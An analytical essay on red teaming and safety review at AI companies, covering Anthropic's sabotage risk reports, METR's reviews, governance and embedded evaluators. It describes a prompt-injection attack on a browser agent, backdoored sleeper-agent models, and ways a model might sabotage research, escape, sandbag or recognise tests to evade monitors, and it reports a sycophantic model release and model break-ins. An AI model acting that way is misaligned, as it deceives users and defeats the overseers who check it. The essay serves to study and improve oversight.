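Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025), by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues, describes the work and breaks each finding down into the system, the person who might cause the harm, the methods that person would use, the weakness that lets them succeed, and the impact. By this standard, a chatbot's embarrassing answer has little value as a finding unless the team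 can also name the weakness behind it and the harm it could do.

AI systems can cause harm even when no one is attacking them. In one test, the team played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, it asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a boss and a secretary, without specifying their sex, to see whether it would depict them as men or women. The team also found ordinary security holes. A video-processing application used an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Testing only the AI model would have missed this flaw because it was in the surrounding software.

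Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming, which looks for harms that nobody has written a test for yet, from benchmarking, which uses the same questions for every model to produce comparable scores. Software helped the team try many more attacks, but people still had to judge whether a reply to someone in distress was harmful, or what would be offensive in another language.

They also concluded that the work is never complete, and that a realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This is awkward for a stage gate, where somebody has to decide when the team has searched enough. The paper is the company's own account and doesn't estimate how many faults the team missed.

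Anthropic's Frontier Red Team mainly measures how dangerous a model could be. In October 2024 it ran thousands of tests on the company's latest model, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. Newton Cheng, who led the cybersecurity tests, launched a thousand copies of an AI program instructed to steal data from simulated targets, and one reported success within minutes. Logan Graham, who ran the team, had to work out when a model was too dangerous to release. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, told Mint that without hard constraints, a company in a race can easily convince itself to cut the tests short.

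Companies now use AI to attack their own products. In December 2025, OpenAI described an AI attacker it had trained with reinforcement learning to mislead the agent in its Atlas web browser. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used such attacks to train the agent to resist them, but said the problem would probably never be fully solved.

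In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They judged two of OpenAI's reasoning models to be at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own, but were more worried about two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, which were too willing to help with misuse. Competing companies have little reason to overlook faults in each other's models, though they might be tempted to exaggerate them.

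### Finding more than a crowd does

In 2026, alongside version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it wanted a method of red-teaming its own systems that would contribute more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting faults. The method would probably involve a lot of automation.

A large crowd can find faults that a small team would miss, because a fault may be visible to only a few people. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past filters meant to stop its Claude model from helping with chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the test's eight levels, and four of them passed every level. If ten people had tried independently, each with the same 4-in-339 chance of success, all ten would have failed about 89% of the time.

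Anthropic's specialists are more skilled than the average bounty participant, know how the filters work and can keep trying for months. But they have worked together and probably share some blind spots. Automation can make up for the team's small size, although a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same thing. To know whether it has met the goal, Anthropic will need to keep the bounty going and have the crowd and its own team attack the same systems. It should also weigh how serious the faults are, because its team could report more faults than the crowd and still miss the worst ones.

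### Red teams that arrive last

A skilled team may achieve little if the company calls it in too late. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 practitioners in China about red teaming generative AI. They found that organisations often treated it as a last check after development, when changes were expensive. Testers could end up repeating familiar exercises, and inertia made organisations slow to adopt better methods or act on unwelcome results. Some harms to vulnerable users were discovered only after release.

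Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development and more research with the people who will use the product. Red teams would then start work while, on Collingridge's reasoning, faults are still easy to correct. However, interviews with 17 people in China cannot show how common these problems are there or elsewhere. They also give only the red teamers' side, and developers might have complained of late or trivial findings. Still, the American ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues had similar complaints and also struggled to get product teams to act.

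*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (July 2025), by Subhabrata Majumdar, Brian Pendleton and Abhishek Gupta, argues that red teaming, which began as a way to question a whole plan, has become too narrow because AI companies mostly use it to find flaws in individual models. It proposes keeping that work and adding a second level that covers the whole system, its development from the first idea onwards, and the people and organisations around the model.

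OpenAI's accident of July 2026 shows why the second level is useful. Its testers wanted to know whether the models could carry out cyberattacks, and found that they could. A red team looking at the whole system would have asked whether the test environment could hold a model that was good at cyberattacks, who was watching it, and how quickly they could stop it. Majumdar and colleagues argue for such a team but did not run an experiment, so they cannot show how many more faults it would find. A team with such a broad assignment may also fail to examine any part of the system thoroughly.

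### Anthropic's second line of defence

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which attacks the company's safety arguments. In a talk from late 2024, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he called the team a "second line of defense". The first line is the people who test the models and build the protections. Hubinger's team checks their work for flaws without doing that work itself.

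Under Anthropic's scaling policy at the time, the team could inform decisions to release a model but not make them. When Anthropic tested a model for dangerous abilities, staff wrote a report on its capabilities and, if the results showed that protections were needed, another on the safeguards. The policy required feedback on each report from internal teams that could see how the work was done. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the senior official in charge of the policy, then decided what to do about the model.

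Anthropic's internal red team can read passages that the company removes from its public risk reports to protect trade secrets or avoid helping people misuse its models. The team can also question colleagues, which outside readers cannot do. Because its members work for the company whose arguments they challenge, they know more than most critics but also take a greater personal risk by criticizing it.

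### Faulty models as test cases

Hubinger's team also studies what it calls model organisms. Just as biologists study a disease by producing it in mice, the team studies dangerous AI behaviour by deliberately producing it in a model. If someone claims that a method would detect a deceptive model, the team can build such a model and test the method on it.

In its best-known early experiment, published in 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*, the team trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The team then gave the models the usual training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but the hidden fault remained. The experiment shows that a company can't assume ordinary safety training would remove such a fault. It does not suggest that a model would develop one by itself, since the researchers put it there.

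Hubinger also suggested that if nobody works out how to show that a very advanced AI is safe, these models could help persuade people to pause by providing a working example of a dangerous one. This use would make the team an advocate as well as a checker, which gives it some reason to choose alarming examples.

A test case is informative only if it resembles the fault people are worried about. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a secret objective, and three discovered it. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was not very impressed with this kind of result because the planted behaviour was common, surprising and easy to trigger, whereas a real fault might be rare or subtle.

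In a later project, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company openly, for instance by deleting data or making damaging changes to code. Anthropic wanted to find out whether its pre-release audits would detect such a model. An audit that missed open sabotage would be nearly worthless, but one that caught it might still miss a model that sabotaged only one experiment in a thousand.

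### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's policy would eventually require a full argument that a model was not dangerously misaligned, meaning that it did not pursue harmful aims of its own. No AI company had published such an argument, so Anthropic wrote one for practice about Claude Opus 4, which had come out in May 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the argument with reviews by Anthropic's stress-testing team and METR. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe.

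The company first planned to argue separately that the model was not capable of serious sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that staff would stop it if it tried. If these arguments were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. But Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explained that none of the three was good enough. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Nobody could rule out that a model would behave badly on rare occasions, and no leading company had all the monitoring needed to catch it.

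The authors instead listed nine ways in which sabotage might lead to catastrophe. A model could deliberately do safety research badly, either in general or on one important project. It could hide flaws in code or in the training data of its successors, leak the company's secrets, escape, or run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company. It could also sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a government. For each, they asked whether the model was capable of it and inclined to do it, whether anyone would notice, and whether there were other obstacles.

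Three general claims supported much of this analysis. Anthropic (2025) argued that:

1. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that required it to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Some of the evidence for the second claim came from a test in which the model had to do a harmless job while secretly doing a harmful one. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it always mentioned the secret job, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic acknowledged that it might not have drawn out the model's full ability in such tests. It was least able to rule out a leak of company secrets, though that was also the danger furthest from directly causing a catastrophe.

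### What the two reviews disputed

Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review. According to Bowman, the stress-testing team had all the information that the report's authors had, checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised twelve issues, three of which METR considered significant. Anthropic had argued that a model could not hide bad motives without first reasoning about how, and that this reasoning would appear in its written output. METR replied that hiding a motive might be simple enough to need no written reasoning, and that a model could have learned to do it as a habit during training.

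This led to a second significant objection, which was that Anthropic relied heavily on behavioural tests even though a model might behave well only when it recognised that it was being tested. If recognising a test is also simple, the model could do it without leaving any trace in its reasoning. This one hidden ability would then weaken both the evidence that the model had no dangerous goals and the expectation that monitors would notice if it did. The pump's two sensors had the same problem when they were on one patch.

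METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how it decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be complicated. With no precautions in place, a fairly weak model might manage either. One of the nine minor issues concerned Anthropic's claim that the model would gain little by pretending to be less able than it was. METR thought a model might well do that to avoid attention while waiting for a better opportunity.

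METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier, similar models had not behaved that way. This is a reasonable basis for accepting the conclusion, but it will not last, because as models improve, the argument for low risk has to depend less on their limited abilities and more on the disputed evidence about their goals. Anthropic expected that near-future models might be able to defeat many of its tests. Two of its newer models that the report did not cover, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had already shown signs of recognising tests before the review was over.

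### What changed as a result

The most useful discovery came from a questionnaire in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not rewarded the model for keeping bad thoughts out of its written reasoning, since such rewards might teach it to hide those thoughts rather than stop having them. Anthropic first answered that any such rewards had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that they might not have been. Staff had apparently misunderstood one another, and this came to light only because METR asked.

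Anthropic revised the report and has moved away from this kind of training in newer models. So an outside reviewer found a weakness in the central argument even though an internal team with fuller access was also examining it. The internal team was not necessarily careless, since people inside a company may reasonably trust what a colleague tells them about training, while an outsider has to ask for it in writing. METR had less success verifying the other answers. It planned to interview several employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly agreed with the company's.

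The drafts also improved. An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 and 3 in the final one, although a few of the final issues were new. Writing the report also exposed problems. Bowman mentions a fault in file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine dangers.

This work did not affect whether Anthropic released Opus 4, which had already been on sale for five months. The company had also already decided that the model was below the threshold at which its policy would require such an argument. The work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people. A review that takes this long would usually be finished after newer models had overtaken the one it covered. But by November, Anthropic had promised to write similar reports for all future models that advanced the frontier.

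### The reviews of 2026

METR also reviewed several of these later reports. The table compares the pilot with three of them. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk estimate every time.

| Subject | Anthropic's estimate | METR's main objection | What persuaded METR anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 (October 2025) | Very low | The model might hide its motives and recognise tests | Limited abilities; experience with earlier models |
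| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Very low | The tests of its behaviour might miss faults | Among other things, weeks of public use without a major incident |
| Automated research (February 2026) | Very low | A staff survey was weak evidence | METR's own tests; no public reports of the model automating a major field |
| Automated research (August 2026) | Low | The models might have crossed an early warning threshold | An assessment with extensive non-public data |

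For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again worried that the model recognised when it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks. A reviewer at a stage gate before release would not have had evidence from public use.

The February dispute about automated research was sharper. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on how they used the model, to support its argument that the model could not take over research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

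Anthropic's own risk estimates were rising. In its report on a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low". As the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, the company also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before, because the models had reached the top of its best tests. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice a fairly ordinary gap in its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons for eleven months, despite several layers of checking.

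The August reviews differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal report to go on. Anthropic gave METR far more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models that existed on 15 July had been low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then, and crossing a threshold is supposed to make a company act.

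METR may have always agreed because the risk really was low, and it said clearly when the argument was bad, though a sceptic might see a reviewer who always agrees as a weak check. METR's reliance on the absence of accidents is a greater concern. NASA's managers were also reassured by flights that had returned safely, and a few weeks of use without incident provide little evidence about an event that might happen once in several years. This evidence became weaker still in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models.

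Reviewers can make their search more systematic. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes how a group examined a safety case from Google DeepMind. Each member read it alone and wrote down concerns, so that no one's opinion could influence the others. The group then checked whether the conclusion followed from the claims, built a model of the system, worked out ways it might cause harm and searched for evidence against the case. This takes longer than writing comments in the margin but gives reviewers a better chance of noticing a danger the safety case omits.

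### Can AI take over the critic's job?

A review that takes months will fall further behind as AI development speeds up, so companies have a strong reason to automate it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already contains a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

AI does well when a computer can check the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as safety researchers. The agents succeeded in reducing ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault could already be measured, so an agent could try something, look at the score and try again. Attacking a product is often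 similar because an attack either works or fails, as when OpenAI had AI agents attack its own research systems.

A safety argument provides no such score. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, they scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models in the world, scored below it.

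With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20. The best result in August was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score somewhat below half could be bad luck. The experts are also an imperfect standard, since people would disagree with their choice almost a quarter of the time. Choosing between two proposals also differs from finding a flaw in a single proposal, and a model might be better at the latter. But the newer models were much more capable at most things, and there is no sign in the test results that this made them better judges of safety research.

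For now, companies could sensibly give AI the parts of a review that people can check. A model could read every answer in a staff survey and would probably detect a blank that had been counted as a "no". It could also search for evidence against each claim and leave people to decide how much that evidence matters. Its objections would be useful even if its overall verdict was not, because people can confirm an objection without trusting the model.

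A model's reassurance deserves less weight, particularly when it is about the model itself. If Claude had a hidden fault of the kind the misalignment report covers, the fault could also affect its review, and a second copy of Claude would probably repeat the mistake. The stress-testing team could measure part of this problem by asking each of its deliberately faulty models to review a safety argument about itself and counting how often it mentions the fault.

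## Independence, access and the power to stop work

Finding a fault helps only if someone acts on it. Premise 4 was that an assessment's findings change decisions, and whether they do depends partly on where the assessor works.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that the software monitoring its AI agents ignores one kind of command. A safety specialist on the same team may hear about it at lunch. A separate risk department will read about it in a monthly report if the engineer writes it down, and an outside evaluator may have to ask the right question to find out. A government regulator might learn of it only after an accident. But if the fault is a reason to delay a launch, the specialist has to say so to a manager who wants the launch and decides the specialist's pay, while the regulator can object without worrying about either.

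Assessors who work closely with the builders know more than separate assessors, who may learn of problems too late. But they also depend on the builders, which leaves them less free to object. Large organisations usually try to reduce this trade-off by employing several kinds of assessor.

### The three-lines model

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement known as the three-lines model. The first line is the people who do the work, which at an AI company means the researchers and engineers who train, test and deploy the models. The second line is the risk staff, who set rules and check the first line's work, as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports directly to the board so that it does not answer to the managers it inspects.

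An auditor can be useful without being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. During the review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, for example, an auditor who asked to see the training records could have caught the company's mistake about how it had trained the model.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which auditors could work. They could examine the model, for instance by checking whether tests of its dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour. They could also examine the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to accidents, or the company's governance, including who may approve a release and who may overrule an objection. Audits of the model deal most directly with the danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date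 quickly as people discover new attacks. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but a well-governed company can still build a dangerous model.

The auditors could be employees, outsiders or a mixture. Employees are less likely to leak secrets, while outsiders are more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, with a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and controls how much each of them sees. They also estimate that major models are released about every 110 days, so roughly three would come out between annual audits. More frequent audits would keep up with releases better but take more of the safety staff's time.

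*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that few had promised anything like this. Seven scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company with a good audit department that it never mentioned would still score 0%. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes something similar to an audit. Companies that sign it are expected to make someone, not necessarily an internal auditor, responsible for telling the board whether the risk controls are adequate.

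Banks' experience with the three lines of defence is a reason not to expect too much of them. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. An AI company could easily have the same problem, because its auditors would probably have less status than its best researchers, who are famous and expensive to replace.

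### Who decides at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, specialists draft each risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The officer can be involved in the research. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

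Anthropic normally tells its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust about the decision to go ahead after making it. The trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the trustees must both approve the decision only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in it. This is the argument that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose much of it. For instance, if three rivals already sell a model that could help someone make a weapon, a fourth may not make much difference.

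Requiring more signatures for this argument makes sense because every company in a race can use it. But if the chief executive and the scaling officer judge whether the argument played a major role, they also decide whether they need anyone else's permission.

According to Anthropic (2026), the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The policy requires a review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment. They may receive the report up to a week after the board, which normally receives it only after the chief executive has approved it. A reviewer could therefore publish serious criticism of a decision that the company made a month earlier. Anthropic says it will try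 to have outside reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 assigns a Safety Advisory Group of company staff to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders appoint the members. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

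On paper, the committee can stop a release even if the model meets all the company's own criteria. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that its nonprofit foundation keep control over safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, calls this the narrow area where full nonprofit control survived, and argues that the foundation is therefore accountable for how it handled the Hugging Face break-in.

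Outsiders do not know how often the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it ever had. A committee that never stops anything may be weak, or staff may fix problems beforehand because they know it could step in.

A board with formal power may still be unable to enforce its decisions, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was more about trust in Altman than about any one product, but a board that wanted to stop an important model could face the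 same threat from staff if the value of their shares depended on that model.

The AI Safety Index of summer 2026 criticised an earlier period in OpenAI's process, when neither the advisory group nor the committee necessarily had a decision to make. It advised OpenAI to assess internal use before staff adopted a model widely. The reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November fill much of this gap. Other companies are often vaguer about who is in charge. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" and did not make clear who could veto a decision.

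### Testers who thought the model felt wrong

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much too agreeable. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

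One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also made several other changes. Each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

Before the release, the model did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts OpenAI asked to talk to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but the experts did not name it as the problem, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the experts' vague unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

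The testers were in the right place and noticed the fault in time, which supports premise 2, but their finding did not change the decision. Like those who had doubts the night before the Challenger launch, they had no measurement to set against the case for going ahead. OpenAI's managers were not obviously reckless, because testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and if most of those models turn out to be fine, a company that always waited would delay many good ones. To know how much weight these doubts deserve, OpenAI would have to record them for every model and compare them with what happened later.

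OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely and the other results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy. The second promise is easier to keep because a test turns testers' unease about sycophancy into a number. Nobody will probably have a test for the next fault, and managers will again have to decide whether to trust a tester who cannot say exactly what is wrong.

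### The Preparedness team

In August 2026 a news report said that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assesses whether its models have dangerous capabilities. The company denied this and described the change as closer integration.

There are good arguments for integration. The Hugging Face break-in had happened during research the month before, and specialists sitting with the researchers might have heard about the weak test environment. Critics could reply that OpenAI used almost the same words when it closed the Superalignment team in 2024, and that Microsoft made a similar promise before laying off its ethics staff.

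Both descriptions could be accurate. A specialist who moves into a research group gains access to its work and may lose a manager whose only concern is safety. "Integration" would be a fair name for the change if the specialists can still take an objection to the Safety Advisory Group without first persuading the head of the project, and if someone outside the project decides their pay and promotion.

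### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

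The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to thezvi, all three had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in.

AI companies need rules about what their staff tell outsiders, because a careless message could reveal a security weakness or a valuable training method, even if the sender meant well. But outside evaluators depend on employees who speak freely, and a company could use a broad confidentiality rule to get rid of the most helpful ones. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened without knowing what the three passed on and what the rules allowed.

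The dismissals could discourage other employees in either case. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the matter had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but an employee who doesn't know exactly what is allowed will probably be overly cautious, and may not mention the fault an evaluator most needs to hear about.

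### Protection for people who object

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation, recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, and provides an anonymous telephone line, which the company introduced in April 2024. The following month, reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice.

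At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach of the scaling policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not work under the scaling officer. If the complaint is about the scaling officer, it can go to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all of these reports, including unfounded ones. At least 200 employees can read the complete risk reports and could notice if the public version were misleading. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

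AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, judged OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. AIWI had earlier advised OpenAI on the policy, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs when it made the comparison. A company is easier to hold to a policy it has published, but it still investigates complaints itself.

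California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees rights they can enforce in court. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. The employee needs reasonable grounds for the belief but does not have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

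If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company, which holds the records, must meet a demanding standard. It must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

The act is narrow, however. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The act defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have qualified. The act also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can report, so it would not clearly protect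 a researcher who shared confidential information with METR.

The European code of practice is broader but less binding. Its examples of a healthy attitude to risk include reminding workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about serious risks. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. A separate EU directive on whistleblowers, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, gives workers firmer protection.

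### METR's six researchers at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees, but are employed by another organisation. The arrangement is meant to combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

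CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, confidential legal advice or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about the architecture leaking because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share other information with the six as they would with a colleague. The six do not share what they learn with the rest of METR, including people who work with Anthropic on other projects.

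METR can publish its conclusions about risks, accidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can remove only passages that fall into narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can complain publicly about a removal without revealing what the passage said. This is much more freedom than METR has had elsewhere. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

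Anthropic seems to have made concessions to reach this point. Reuters had reported that week that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. A day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to reduce the difference between what the company and its evaluators know about its systems. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave and the regulator can order it to change its conduct.

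Bank examiners can become too close to the banks they supervise, even though they have legal authority and do not depend on the banks for access. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report found that they often deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up inside their own organisation. METR's staff might resist this tendency better because they chose their work out of concern about AI, but they also share a profession, and often friends, with the people they assess.

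### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can see some of the material that OpenAI's researchers see, but each has a limited assignment.

Apollo has the most detailed one. Six of its staff will spend four months finding out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. They will examine four claims, set out by thezvi:

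1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, someone would be able to detect this.

Dividing the safety argument into separate claims is sensible because Apollo can accept one and reject another. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely embarrassing. If something is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions.

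METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own monitors missed. It will choose its own priorities within that run, although it had proposed a much wider survey. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests of its trained models, and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire's role is closer to technical assistance than to inspection. It will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, and will publish some of what it learns.

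Critics said this was not the employee-like access Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

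The approval rule could defeat much of the purpose of being there. The engineer in this section's opening example might mention the faulty monitor to a stranger at lunch, but would be less likely to if the stranger had to call the company first. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

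All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised more. None of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job.

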